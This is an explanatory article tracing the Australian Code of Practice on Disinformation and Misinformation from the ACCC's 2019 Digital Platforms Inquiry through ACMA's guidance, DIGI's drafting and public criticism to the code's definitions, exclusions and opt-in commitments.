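# Origins of the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation

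## From the 2019 competition inquiry to the request for a voluntary code

The *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021) is a voluntary code under which technology companies commit to act against false and harmful content on their services in Australia. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), which represents large technology companies there, published it on 22 February 2021. The Australian government had requested a code fourteen months earlier, in response to a competition inquiry that had recommended a stronger code, one that a regulator could enforce with penalties.

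The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ran the inquiry. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, later became responsible for overseeing the code. The code is a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and handles compliance itself. Under co-regulation, a public regulator approves the rules an industry writes and can act against companies that break them.

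In ordinary usage, disinformation is false information that someone creates or spreads to cause harm, while misinformation is false information that people spread without meaning harm, as when someone shares a bogus cure they believe works. Some writers add malinformation, which is accurate information that people spread in bad faith to do damage. Usage varies, and the 2021 code has its own definitions.

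### The ACCC's two recommendations

To get changes to media law through the Senate in September 2017, the government agreed to an inquiry into Google, Facebook and other digital platforms, according to Australian Competition Law's *Inquiry into digital platforms*, a page on a legal reference website. In December it directed the ACCC to study how search engines, social media and content aggregators affected competition in media and advertising. The terms of reference focused particularly on the choice and quality of news, as the opening of the ACCC's *Digital Platforms Inquiry* explains, so the competition regulator also made proposals about false news stories. The government released the final report on 26 July 2019. Two of its 23 recommendations, numbers 14 and 15, led to the code, and Australian Competition Law's *Digital Platforms Inquiry* reproduces both in full.

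Recommendation 14 dealt with credibility signalling, which means showing users how trustworthy a news source is, for example by labels or ranking. The ACCC was content to leave the platforms' efforts voluntary, but it wanted an independent regulator, such as ACMA, to monitor them. The regulator would have the power to obtain data from the platforms, publish findings and recommend regulation if the efforts proved ineffective.

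In Recommendation 15, the ACCC proposed requiring every digital platform with more than one million monthly active users in Australia to implement an industry code for handling complaints about disinformation. The code would cover only news and journalism, or content presented as such, and only complaints that met a threshold of "serious public detriment", which the code itself would define. Suitable responses to a complaint would range up to removing particularly harmful material. The drafters were also to consider how to deal with malinformation.

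The regulator's powers, by contrast, were wide. It would register and enforce the code, gather information to investigate systemic breaches, and impose sanctions large enough to deter them. It would publish frequent reports on the complaints platforms received and report to the government each year on compliance. If the industry failed to submit an acceptable code within nine months of a government decision, the regulator would introduce a mandatory standard. After two years it would review the code and could recommend heavier regulation.

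Katrina Dang of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing for Conventus Law (2019), pointed out that the ACCC justified the high threshold by the weight of the enforcement and penalties it proposed. Dang also noted that dissatisfied users could have taken their complaints to the regulator, and that the scheme would have needed new legislation. ACCC chair Rod Sims argued for compulsion in general terms in *Holistic, dynamic reforms needed to address dominance of digital platforms*, the press release that accompanied the report. He summed up the dominant platforms' response to the inquiry's concerns as "trust us", and said the issues were too important to leave to the companies.

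### What the government changed

The Australian Government responded on 12 December 2019, after a twelve-week consultation that drew more than 100 written submissions. Its response, *Regulating in the digital age* (2019), lists Recommendations 14 and 15 in a single entry marked "support in principle".

The most important change was from an enforceable code to a voluntary one. The government would ask "the major digital platforms" to develop a code or codes, but set no user threshold for which companies had to take part. It also dropped registration, sanctions and the nine-month limit backed by a mandatory standard.

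The government also asked for the code to cover the subject of Recommendation 14. Platforms would set out how they planned to help Australians judge the quality of news, as well as what they would do about disinformation. This made the code broader than the one the ACCC had proposed, which covered only the handling of complaints.

ACMA would oversee the code's development and report on the adequacy of the platforms' measures and the wider impact of disinformation, with a first report due by June 2021. The government offered it no power to punish breaches or compel companies to hand over data, even though Recommendation 14, the milder of the ACCC's proposals, had included a power to obtain data.

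The government promised to evaluate the voluntary code in 2021 and, if it fell short, to "consider the need for" further measures. In the same document, it was firmer about a separate code on bargaining between platforms and news publishers, for which it set a deadline of November 2020 and named a mandatory code as a possible consequence of failure. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Government Response to ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry*, a law firm's commentary, describes the government as having adopted the ACCC's recommendation on disinformation. The government did take up the topic, but it largely did not adopt the means the ACCC had recommended.

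The government explained its approach by saying that it wanted to balance any intervention against freedom of expression and keep Australia in line with initiatives abroad. It also saw disinformation as a problem for industry, civil society and governments to tackle together, partly through education. When ACMA published its guidance for the code the following June, the communications minister, Paul Fletcher, returned to free speech, saying in *Protecting Australians from misinformation on digital platforms* (2020), "Digital platforms will not become general arbiters of truth in our everyday conversations." This concern gives some reason to avoid penalties, since a company that fears a fine has a motive to delete lawful posts when in doubt. But the government did not make that argument in its response, and the ACCC had already tried to limit the risk by confining its code to serious cases.

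The Australia Institute, a think tank, thought the response much too weak. In *Disinformation is the real winner in government’s light touch response*, a briefing note for the institute's Centre for Responsible Technology, Guiao called disinformation the most urgent of the issues before the government and said a voluntary code fell well short of what was needed. Guiao argued mainly that companies such as Facebook were already making voluntary efforts, which had repeatedly failed to control harmful disinformation. A defender of the government could reply that a published code, with a regulator reporting on it, requires more of a company than scattered efforts of its own choosing. Europe had been trying such a code for more than a year.

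### The European model

The government named one precedent, the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, which platforms and advertising bodies agreed on in September 2018. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2018) described it as the world's first set of voluntary industry standards against disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that October, Microsoft in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

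The EU code defines disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that is created and spread for economic gain or to deceive the public, and that could cause public harm, such as a threat to democratic processes, health or security. Signatories choose from a list of commitments: cutting off advertising revenue to those who spread disinformation, making political advertising more transparent, acting against fake accounts and bots, helping users to report disinformation and find authoritative sources, and giving researchers access to data. They report on their own progress each year. Dang noted in Conventus Law that signatories face no penalty for breaking or leaving the code.

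Criticism began before any company had signed. The Commission had set up the Sounding Board, a panel of media, civil society, fact-checking and academic representatives, to comment on the draft. The panel delivered *The Sounding Board’s Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-called Code of Practice* (2018) on 24 September 2018. It found no common approach in the text, no meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives and no tools for compliance or enforcement, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *EFJ rejects the Platforms’ so-called “Code of Practice” on disinformation* (2018).

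Experience confirmed part of this. After the platforms' first annual reports, the Commission and the association of European media regulators complained that the companies had supplied too little data, particularly for individual countries, and that the code lacked adequate benchmarks for judging progress. The regulators credited the code with a positive effect but suggested that it might need a "co-regulatory backstop", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation*. In September 2020, while the Australian code was still being prepared, the European Commission's *Disinformation* (2020) called the European code a very valuable instrument and attributed its shortcomings mainly to its self-regulatory nature.

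The European record supported both sides to a degree. A voluntary code had got the largest companies to take part and report, but they had not reported enough for anyone to tell whether their measures worked.

### ACMA's position paper

ACMA already had most of this evidence when it told the platforms what it expected of them. It published its paper *Misinformation and news quality on digital platforms in Australia* (2020) on 26 June 2020, after discussions with DIGI, seven technology companies and several foreign regulators. The paper contains eight positions and a model for the code. ACMA warned that it would not accept an attempt to "simply rebadge existing codes" from overseas.

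ACMA departed most from both the ACCC and the EU by asking for a code that covered misinformation as well as disinformation. It used "misinformation" as an umbrella term for all potentially harmful false, misleading or deceptive information, including deliberate campaigns. One reason it gave was that harm does not depend on intent. During the 2019–20 bushfires, people had shared old photographs as if they were current, along with a theory that arsonists had cleared the way for a railway between Sydney and Melbourne. During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims about cures had reportedly led people to injure themselves, and a theory linking the virus to 5G networks had led to attacks on transmitters in Britain.

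ACMA also argued on practical grounds that a code limited to proven malice would miss much of the harmful material. A platform that has to act quickly often cannot tell why someone posted a falsehood, and organised campaigns work by getting ordinary users to repeat their messages. Falsity can be as hard to establish as motive. ACMA cited a Reuters Institute study of 225 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation, in which 59 per cent reworked existing and often true material and 38 per cent was entirely invented.

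Some of the evidence complicated the argument. In the same Reuters Institute study, politicians, celebrities and other prominent people accounted for 20 per cent of the claims but 69 per cent of the engagement on social media, so ordinary users were not the main source of reach, at least in public posts. ACMA's summary also gives 66 per cent as the share of people who encountered COVID-19 misinformation on social media, but in the paper's appendix that figure is a share of those who had encountered misinformation at all. The point about intent still stands, since a celebrity's motives are no easier to prove than anyone else's.

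A broader scope increased concern about free speech, so ACMA proposed graduated responses. Platforms would remove content that posed a high risk of severe and immediate harm, such as false medical advice that could kill someone, and use labels, context or media education for lesser risks. They would not have to remove a post merely because it was false. ACMA also wanted platforms to act on what it called chronic harms, such as a slow loss of trust in public institutions. The 2021 code was narrower on this point.

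The first three of the eight positions dealt with the code's scope. ACMA preferred a single code for the whole industry, written for consumers and suited to Australia. It wanted the code to cover all kinds of news and information, including advertising and widely shared posts in large private groups, and to explain how platforms decide which sources are of good quality. The code should apply at least to search engines, social media and aggregators with one million monthly active users in Australia. This was the ACCC's earlier threshold, but it was now only an expectation. ACMA left out news outlets, reasoning that they already had their own codes and were not key distributors of misinformation.

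In its fourth position, ACMA recommended an outcomes-based code, which sets the results to be achieved and lets each company choose how to achieve them. To avoid Europe's difficulties, it asked each signatory to publish an action plan with performance indicators, report against it at least once a year, and have the reports independently audited. The fifth position was that signatories should support research and share data. The remaining three concerned procedure: public consultation on the draft, a complaints system with free access to independent dispute resolution, and a representative body to administer the code, together with a compulsory review.

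The model that went with these positions had three objectives and six outcomes.

| Objective | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Reduce the impact of potentially harmful misinformation | 1. Users are less likely to come across it. 2. Users can easily report it. |
| Empower users to identify the quality of news and information | 3. Users are better equipped to judge quality. 4. Users can see who is behind political and issue-based advertising and sponsored content. |
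| Strengthen the transparency and accountability of measures against misinformation | 5. Users know what the platform is doing about misinformation. 6. Users have an effective way to complain under the code. |

ACMA's own account of outcomes-based regulation included enforcement when a company fails to achieve an outcome, but ACMA expected to have no formal role in enforcing the code. It could put pressure on the platforms only through the report due in June 2021. ACMA told them it would look at how widely they had consulted and how many of them had signed. If there was no code by June 2021, or if major companies stayed out, ACMA might treat that as evidence that self-regulation was unlikely to work, and the government could decide on a mandatory code. ACMA expected the voluntary code to be in place by December 2020, which gave the platforms, working through DIGI, about six months to write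 it.

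## Drafting, consultation and launch

The companies the government had asked for a code worked through DIGI, a non-profit association whose founding members were Google, Facebook, Twitter and Verizon Media, then the owner of Yahoo. The UTS Centre for Media Transition's *Discussion Paper on an Australian Voluntary Code of Practice for Disinformation* (2020) also names four associate members: eBay, GoFundMe, Change.org and Redbubble, an online marketplace for artists' designs. Google, Facebook and Twitter all ran services that ACMA expected the code to cover, so DIGI was writing rules for its own members. This is normal in self-regulation, but critics of the draft objected to it.

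DIGI commissioned the Centre for Media Transition, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), to help prepare the code and an accompanying discussion paper. The centre drew on First Draft, an international organisation that verified news and taught people to recognise false information. It is hard to tell how much the two shaped the code itself. According to Newsport, DIGI said at the launch that it had developed the code "with assistance from" both. In its own short account, the centre mentions only research for the discussion paper. DIGI evidently contributed to that paper too, since the introduction refers to DIGI's associates as "our other members".

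### The discussion paper

DIGI published the paper on 19 October 2020. In it, the centre set out choices the drafters would have to make, starting with how to treat intent. First Draft used the usual distinction between misinformation and disinformation, which depends on whether someone meant to cause harm. The EU code considered only the intent to deceive, and judged harm by its likely effect. A 2019 British government white paper considered the intent both to deceive and to cause harm.

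One of the centre's examples shows why intent is a poor guide, because the same claim spread from organised deceivers to people who believed it and then to professional journalists. The hashtag #ArsonEmergency appeared in November 2019, during the bushfires, and in early 2020 about 300 inauthentic accounts promoted it in a sustained effort. Genuine users then began using it. *The Australian*, a national newspaper, reported that police had arrested more than 180 alleged arsonists since the start of 2019. But the police statement behind many such headlines covered 183 people who had faced legal action over fire-related offences, some for carelessly discarding cigarettes.

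The centre suggested that regulation might work better if it focused on conduct rather than content, because intention is hard to establish. A platform can often detect that one operator is running hundreds of accounts, even if it doesn't know why. But a conduct test misses people who spread falsehoods openly. Another of the centre's examples was Pete Evans, a celebrity chef who promoted a US$15,000 "bio light" in a Facebook video in April 2020, prompting an investigation by Australia's medicines regulator. Evans did not use fake accounts, so a code limited to inauthentic conduct would not have applied.

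The centre pointed to a five-level scale of harm from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact: risk to life, economic harm, interference in democracy, disengagement from democracy, and no harm. The centre thought regulation had an obvious role in preventing deaths but was less likely to have a direct role in stopping people from disengaging from democracy. ACMA had wanted platforms to deal with such slow harms as well.

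The centre's main worry about free speech was that people might use the code to silence political opponents. Politicians exaggerate, many factual claims are difficult to verify, and people sometimes call a statement misinformation when they merely disagree with it. The centre cited a safeguard in the EU code, under which governments should not compel companies to delete lawful content solely because it is thought false, and companies should not voluntarily adopt policies of doing so. DIGI's final code includes only the part about government compulsion, which leaves platforms free to remove lawful falsehoods.

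Satire raised a smaller difficulty. Although an exemption for humour is easy to justify, the centre noted First Draft's view that a joke can become misinformation once someone shares it believing it is true. In February 2020, for example, an Australian couple quarantined on a cruise ship near Tokyo posted on Facebook that a drone had delivered wine to them. News outlets abroad repeated the story before the couple explained that it was a joke for their friends.

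### The draft and its critics

The discussion paper accompanied DIGI's draft, the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation*. The public had about five weeks, until 24 November, to comment. *Digital industry publishes draft fake news code* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) reported that companies could opt in to one or more of the draft's measures. The draft's six objectives included reducing users' exposure to disinformation, limiting the advertising revenue available to those who spread it, supporting research and publicising what platforms were doing. The suggested measures included setting up complaints systems, removing or flagging content, lowering its ranking, and notifying users who had engaged with disinformation.

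The draft did not cover misinformation. In its *ACMA disinformation code submission* (2020), the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI), which campaigns for a sustainable news industry, summarised the draft's definition of disinformation as inauthentic conduct that deceives or harms the public, or that benefits a user economically at the public's expense. DIGI had followed the centre's suggestion about conduct but not ACMA's request for a code covering all harmful falsehoods. PIJI acknowledged that the narrower scope was consistent with the government's original request, which had mentioned only disinformation, but recommended the wider one.

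PIJI mainly argued that good journalism improves the information people find online, and that the draft did too little to help users recognise it. It wanted a clear framework for assessing the quality of news and ways of signalling that quality to users. DIGI could not easily dismiss this objection, because the government had asked for a code on "disinformation and news quality" and the draft's title mentioned only disinformation. However, a shared framework would have required rival companies to agree on what makes a news outlet good, and publishers with low ratings would have disputed their judgement. PIJI's *Disinformation and news quality code* (2021) also called for public action plans, oversight by an independent authority, and practical definitions of terms such as "harm", "public benefit" and "inauthentic accounts".

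Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns for privacy and other rights online, questioned whether a code about content could solve the problem. It believed that disinformation was endemic to certain advertising models, opaque algorithms and the collection and sale of personal data (Floreani, 2021, *Submission*). If that is right, removing or labelling posts would not address the causes. The draft's objective on advertising covered the money that flows to people who spread disinformation, but not the money that platforms make by holding users' attention.

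Reset Australia, the local affiliate of an international group that campaigns against digital threats to democracy, shared this diagnosis and made the most detailed criticisms. Its *Submission on the Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation* supported all six objectives and accepted that platforms needed different measures, but objected to the "opt-in, buffet-style" design, under which a company could ignore the code without consequence. Reset expected Europe's problems to recur in Australia, citing the European Commission's complaints about missing data. It also criticised DIGI for copying the EU code's structure without correcting its known faults.

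Reset also objected to DIGI's role as administrator. It argued that an industry association is neither impartial nor obliged to put the public interest first, so an independent body should run the code or at least share the task, with ACMA leading the oversight. It asked for two sets of indicators, one measuring the results of each company's policies and the other measuring how common disinformation was in Australia and what effect it had. The second matters more for judging whether a code works, because a company can report millions of deleted posts while the total amount of disinformation keeps growing. To gather such evidence, Reset suggested that a regulator audit the platforms' recommendation algorithms, with the companies obliged to cooperate.

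Reset went further in public in December 2020, when its executive director, Chris Cooper, said that DIGI had "watered down the failed EU Code", according to Reset Tech Australia's *Google, Facebook's weak disinformation code sets Australia up to repeat failures*. Reset's submission only partly supports that charge. It identifies one commitment that DIGI had left out, to encourage research into disinformation and political advertising, but otherwise stresses how similar the two codes were. The complaint that companies would face no penalty was accurate, but it applied equally to the European code. Reset also wanted the government to make platforms publish a "live list" of the most viral COVID-19 content, as Technology Decisions' *Reset Australia condemns Google, Facebook disinformation code* (2020) reported, which would have let outsiders track false claims without waiting for a company's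 annual report.

The Australia Institute's Centre for Responsible Technology, which had already criticised the government's choice of a voluntary code, also made a submission. In *Submission*, Guiao summarised the Centre's view that DIGI's approach was "business as usual" and fell short of ACMA's expectations.

### From draft to final text

The first of DIGI's two substantial additions was misinformation, which it added to both the title and the definitions so that the final code could cover false content spread by ordinary users as well as by bots and fake accounts. However, the *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* still limits its objective on advertising revenue to disinformation. The code could therefore cover someone who sincerely promotes false cures, but the objective of cutting off advertising income would not apply to them.

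The definition of disinformation also seems to have changed. If PIJI's summary of the draft is accurate, the draft code covered inauthentic conduct if it involved economic gain at the public's expense. In the final version, the content must be reasonably likely to harm democratic processes or public goods such as health and safety.

The second addition was an objective on political advertising, which brought the total to seven. Companies that adopt it undertake to help users see who is behind a political advertisement, as ACMA had asked in its June model. The objective does not cover whether an advertisement's claims are true, although Reset had urged DIGI to follow best practice on truth in political advertising, and the discussion paper had cited an Australia Institute finding that 84 per cent of Australians supported laws on the subject.

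It is less certain that DIGI tightened the test of harm. Reset quoted the draft as referring to an "imminent or serious threat", whereas the final code requires a threat to be "imminent and serious". Only the first wording would cover a grave harm that builds up over years. Yet Reset also complained that the word "imminent", which DIGI kept, excluded the slow erosion of public trust. That complaint makes little sense if seriousness alone was enough. Reset may have misquoted or misread the draft, so its quotation is weak evidence of a change.

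Some of the revision looks hurried. The form at the back of the final code, on which companies nominate their commitments, does not always match the main text. It lists notifying users exposed to disinformation, a measure much like one that Bushell-Embling had reported in the draft. The corresponding line in the main text suggests only the vaguer "providing transparency about actions taken". DIGI apparently dropped the more specific measure and forgot to update the form. This had little practical effect, because both were only examples of what a company might do.

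DIGI said a "robust public consultation process" had informed the final code. But the submissions may have made little difference by themselves, because ACMA had already asked for both of the main additions in June 2020, and it was due to report to the government on the code within months. DIGI conceded much less to critics who wanted to reduce the industry's control. The code remained opt-in beyond a small set of minimum commitments, and DIGI remained its administrator, with a committee of signatories and independent members to monitor progress.

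### Launch and signatories

DIGI published the code on 22 February 2021, about two months after the date ACMA had set. The timing was awkward for Facebook, which had removed news from its platform in Australia less than a week earlier, as Gizmodo Australia reported. The code suggested giving priority to credible news sources, among other measures.

Facebook was protesting against another product of the Digital Platforms Inquiry, the bargaining code that would make it and Google negotiate payments to news publishers. The government had first planned a voluntary code but made it mandatory when progress stalled, as ACMA's chair recounted in a speech that May (O'Loughlin, 2021, *Setting standards and rules for a safer digital environment*). After further negotiations with the platforms, parliament passed the law on 25 February, three days after DIGI launched the disinformation code. The companies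 signing the disinformation code therefore had a recent example of what the government might do if a voluntary arrangement failed.

Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and Twitter were the six original signatories. The Star's *Global tech firms in Australia launch anti-disinformation code* (2021) described DIGI as representing all six, but companies could sign without joining DIGI, and its members were not obliged to sign. Verizon Media, one of DIGI's four founding members, was not an original signatory, nor were eBay, GoFundMe or Change.org.

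The software company Adobe signed in May 2021, in the same week as O'Loughlin's speech. O'Loughlin did not mention Apple, which had joined by the end of that month. *The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, lists Apple among eight signatories that issued their first reports in May.

In its June 2020 paper, ACMA named the services it thought a code should cover: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, Google News, Twitter, TikTok, LinkedIn, Apple News and Snapchat. The owners of all but Apple News and Snapchat had signed by the launch. Apple signed later, leaving Snapchat as the only listed service whose owner had not. Amazon, which had taken part in ACMA's early discussions but had no services on the list, did not sign either. The commitments applied only to the products that each signatory nominated, so Microsoft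 could sign without including LinkedIn, and Apple without including Apple News.

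## How the code's commitments work

Under the original text of 22 February 2021, which DIGI has since revised, every signatory must have measures that aim to reduce the spread of disinformation and misinformation, and must report on its progress each year. Almost everything else is optional. The scope of both commitments depends on the code's definitions, because signatories have no duty to act on falsehoods outside those definitions.

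### What counts as disinformation and misinformation

The *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* defines its two title terms in mostly the same words. Both apply to digital content that is "verifiably false or misleading or deceptive" and whose spread is reasonably likely to cause harm. The difference is that disinformation spreads through inauthentic behaviour, whereas misinformation only has to be passed on by users.

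The code defines digital content as content targeted at Australian users on a platform that a signatory owns and operates. This includes material that software, such as artificial intelligence, has produced or altered, so a fabricated video of a doctor counts as well as a written post. Much of what Australians see online comes from people writing for Americans or for no particular audience, and the code does not explain whether such posts count as targeted at Australian users.

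The test of falsity excludes malinformation because malinformation is accurate. But "misleading" can cover genuine material presented in a false context, such as the old photographs that people shared as current during the bushfires.

Inauthentic behaviour includes spam and other deceptive, manipulative or "bulk, aggressive" conduct, whether or not it is automated. It also includes conduct intended to influence online conversations artificially or to encourage users to spread content. Read literally, the last part would cover anyone who ends a post with "please share". The drafters almost certainly didn't intend that, since it would remove most of the difference between the two definitions, but they left each signatory to decide which conduct counts.

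Neither definition depends on whether the person knows the claim is false. Someone who lies under their own name therefore spreads misinformation, while sincere believers who run hundreds of fake accounts spread disinformation. In ordinary usage, these labels would be reversed.

The code defines harm as that which poses an "imminent and serious threat" to democratic political and policymaking processes, such as voter fraud and voting misinformation, or to public goods such as citizens' health, the protection of marginalised or vulnerable groups, public safety and security, and the environment. The word "imminent" fits the environment badly because false claims about climate change do most of their damage slowly.

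In a commentary, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) called the code an "uneasy combination" of ACMA's broad scope and the ACCC's high threshold of harm.

### Excluded services and content

The code applies to search engines and to services that deliver user-generated content, including sponsored and shared posts. A website whose search box relies on another company's engine does not count as a search engine, because it controls neither the index nor the ranking. The code excludes private messaging, email and enterprise services (products designed for a particular organisation, such as cloud storage). The list is open-ended to allow for future services.

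The code excludes messaging services by type, regardless of audience size. In a submission to DIGI's first review of the code, ACMA (2022) pointed out that the messaging service Telegram allowed groups of up to 200,000 people. According to Sadler, in *Big Tech to review voluntary misinformation code*, DIGI defended the exclusion by saying that people expect more privacy in their messages. The code doesn't list news aggregators as excluded services, but they don't clearly fit its description of covered services either. ACMA noted that Apple nevertheless made commitments for Apple News.

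Even on a covered service, the code leaves out some kinds of content:

- material that someone produces in good faith for entertainment, including satire and parody, or for education;
- content that an Australian state or federal government has authorised;
- political advertising, and any content that a registered Australian political party has authorised;
- news that is subject to a published editorial code with content standards, a complaints mechanism or both.

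The code defines political advertising broadly. It includes paid advertisements that are made by parties, concern elections or referendums, or promote the outcome of a political campaign on a social issue. A charity or an industry association can therefore benefit from the exclusion.

These exclusions do not apply when a signatory determines that a specific instance "clearly" falls within the definition of disinformation. A satirical article can therefore fall within the code if a bot network passes it off as news, but not if credulous readers share it. The text is inconsistent on political advertising, because the section on Objective 5 describes such advertising as neither misinformation nor disinformation and includes no exception.

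A signatory may still apply its own rules to excluded content that it considers reasonably likely to cause harm. In August 2021, for example, YouTube suspended the broadcaster Sky News for a week over what it considered repeated breaches of its COVID-19 misinformation policy. ACMA cited this as a case of a platform acting on news despite the exclusion.

### The objectives and the binding minimum

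The code has seven objectives and ten outcomes. Each outcome has numbered measures, which are the actual commitments, often with examples of how a company might carry them out.

| Objective | Outcomes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provide safeguards against harm from disinformation and misinformation | 1a. Signatories help to reduce the risk of harm by adopting a range of measures. | Mandatory |
| | 1b. Users know what behaviour and content signatories prohibit or manage. 1c. Users can report breaches of those policies. 1d. Users can find general information about the response to reports. | Optional on a strict reading |
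| 2. Disrupt advertising and monetisation incentives for disinformation | 2. These incentives are weaker. | Optional |
| 3. Protect the integrity and security of services | 3. Inauthentic behaviour poses less of a risk to them. | Optional |
| 4. Empower consumers to make better informed choices | 4. Users can choose news and factual sources more knowledgeably and are better equipped to spot misinformation. | Optional |
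| 5. Improve awareness of who is behind political advertising | 5. Users are better informed about its source. | Optional |
| 6. Support research | 6. Signatories support independent researchers' efforts to improve public understanding. | Optional |
| 7. Publicise signatories' measures | 7. The public can find out what signatories have done. | Mandatory for the annual report |

Under section 5.2, all signatories must at least commit to Objective 1 "as set out in Outcome 1a" and to an annual report. The nomination form has "Yes" already filled in for only two measures, 5.8 (reducing the spread of false content and users' exposure to it) and 5.28 (the annual report). It leaves the measures for Outcomes 1b, 1c and 1d blank. On this reading, a company could sign without promising to publish a policy on misinformation or to give users a way of reporting it.

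Others have read the minimum more broadly. Gilbert + Tobin treated all of Objective 1 as binding, and DIGI (2023), in a submission on proposed legislation, listed published policies and user reporting among the mandatory commitments. Section 5.2 gives them some support because it refers to "the core Objective 1". However, the form and the rule that a signatory need not comply with commitments it has not nominated both support the narrower reading. DIGI made its statement after the code was revised, so it is better evidence of how DIGI understood the code in 2023 than of what the 2021 text required.

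Measure 5.8 by itself requires little of companies. Their measures must "aim" to reduce the spread of false content, but the code sets no level of reduction. It lists thirteen optional examples, including human review, labels, lower ranking, suspending inauthentic accounts and paying fact-checkers.

Some of the optional objectives cover matters that were central to the government's request. Objective 4 contains much of the code's material on credibility signalling, the subject of the ACCC's Recommendation 14. Companies that adopt it might rank content so that users find diverse perspectives, show how credible a news source is, or promote digital literacy. Measure 5.8 also includes trust indicators and priority for credible news among its examples, but a company could sign the code without specifically committing to help people judge the quality of news.

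Objective 2 concerns the money behind disinformation. A signatory might help advertisers check where their advertisements appear, or restrict advertising on accounts and websites that spread disinformation. Under Objective 3, companies act against fake accounts and malicious bots, but should not prevent people from using pseudonymous or anonymous accounts.

Under Objective 6, signatories promise not to prohibit or discourage good-faith research on their platforms. The code gives two examples: research that follows an accredited Australian university's ethics policies, provided those policies restrict how researchers use and store data, and research the platform has agreed to in writing. A journalist or think tank investigating a company without its agreement has no clear protection.

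### Opting in and withdrawing

A company has three months from signing to nominate its commitments, so the original signatories had until May 2021. On launch day, ACMA's *Digital Platforms commit to action on Disinformation* (2021) encouraged all platforms to adopt every objective and to go further if they could.

On the form, a company is asked to explain briefly why it declines any optional commitment. The form sets no standard for the explanation, and the code gives DIGI no power to reject a poor one. Under the opt-out model that ACMA later recommended, a company would have had to show that a commitment was irrelevant to its service.

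Commitments apply only from the date a company opts in. The company also chooses which products they cover, but the opt-in form has no space for naming them. To find out which services are included, readers have to look in the company's annual report, where the template has companies list the types of service they provide in Australia.

A signatory can withdraw from a single commitment or from the whole code by notifying DIGI. The signatory does not have to give reasons or advance notice, and the code does not require DIGI to announce the change.

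Sadler reported that DIGI later said this flexibility had been key to securing a diverse group of signatories. A commitment on political advertising makes little sense for a company that carries none, but the procedure lets companies decline commitments that are relevant to them just as easily.

### What a company must do about a false post

Under section 5.6, signatories do not have to delete or block lawful content solely because it is or may be false, misleading or deceptive. They also do not have to indicate whether users' posts are true, but they may choose to do either.

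The code contains no duty to remove posts that are both false and harmful, though the word "solely" might seem to leave room for one. Removal appears only among the examples under measure 5.8, where it applies to content spread by inauthentic behaviour. UTS likewise concluded that nothing in the code mandates the censorship of false or misleading content.

Section 6.1 offers guidance on choosing a proportionate response. A company may consider:

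- who is spreading the content, and whether their conduct is automated, coordinated or malicious;
- the kind of service, the community that uses it, and how quickly content spreads there;
- whether the company profits from the content;
- how far an authoritative source can settle whether it is false;
- how near and how severe the likely harm is;
- the company's own size and resources;
- users' freedom of expression, other human rights and privacy.

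The definitions leave motive aside, but here it is a reason for a stronger response. How imminent and severe the harm is affects both whether the code applies and which response to choose. This leaves less room for graduated responses than the list suggests, because the definitions already exclude the milder and slower harms that a label or a lower ranking would naturally suit.

### One claim in four settings

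Suppose that Facebook has nominated its main social network under the code, and a woman in Brisbane posts publicly there that drinking disinfectant cures COVID-19, which she believes. The post is misinformation, at least if it reaches enough people to threaten public health, because the claim is verifiably false and readers who follow the advice could injure themselves the same day. Facebook must have measures that aim to reduce the spread of such content, but it can decide whether to remove this post, label it, show it to fewer people or, after weighing the factors in section 6.1, leave it alone. Missing one post would not in itself breach the code. A false but harmless remedy would be a harder case, because it would endanger people only if they relied on it instead of proper treatment. Australian law on therapeutic goods may also apply to either claim, and it takes priority over the code.

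If the woman sends the same text through WhatsApp, which Facebook also owns, the code requires nothing, because private messaging is an excluded service. This is true even though the advice is just as dangerous, and even if she sends it to a large group. If a recipient then posts it publicly on Facebook, the code covers it again.

If a registered political party issues the claim, Facebook has no duty under the code to limit its spread, because the exclusion covers anything the party has authorised, including unpaid posts. If the party pays for an advertisement and Facebook has adopted Objective 5, Facebook must have policies that help users see who is behind the advertisement, whether or not the cure works. But if the party used fake accounts to spread the claim, Facebook could treat it as disinformation.

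Facebook could also act under its own rules. ACMA reported that YouTube removed 12 paid videos from the United Australia Party in late 2021, and thought the likely reason was a breach of YouTube's misinformation policies. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers individual politicians. The 2021 text does not seem to exclude an unpaid post by an independent member of parliament, because such a post is neither political advertising nor content from a registered party. But according to ACMA, when DIGI began receiving complaints, it treated content from members of parliament and candidates as excluded.

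Finally, suppose the woman instead posts that health officials have invented their statistics for decades. This is false too, and if enough people believe such claims, they may stop listening to official advice. But the damage would build up over years, so the threat is not imminent and the post is neither misinformation nor disinformation under the code. ACMA read the code the same way in its June 2021 report to the government. The executive summary, reprinted in the law blog post *Disinfo* (2022), explains that signatories could comply without acting on content that contributes to such chronic harms.

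The optional commitments might still affect the post. Objective 4 covers users' choices about digital content in general, so a company that has adopted it might show how credible the woman's source is. And if she made the claim days before a referendum on the health system, Facebook could reasonably judge the threat imminent.

### Administration and deadlines

Most of the deadlines run from the code's commencement on 22 February 2021. Signatories had three months, until 22 May, to submit a first report using a template at the back of the code. A company that joined later could not meet that date, and Gilbert + Tobin understood the deadline as three months after a company adopted the code.

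In the template, companies are to report what they have done under each outcome, how they assess their own performance and, "if available", data on trends in Australia. Neither the template nor the code requires performance indicators or an independent audit, both of which ACMA had requested in June 2020.

By 22 August, signatories had to agree on a format and guideline for later reports and set up a complaints facility. The facility would hear complaints that a signatory had broken its commitments and failed to act when someone complained. It would not consider whether a company should have removed or kept a particular post, so a user who reported the disinfectant cure and got no response could not complain to it about that post alone.

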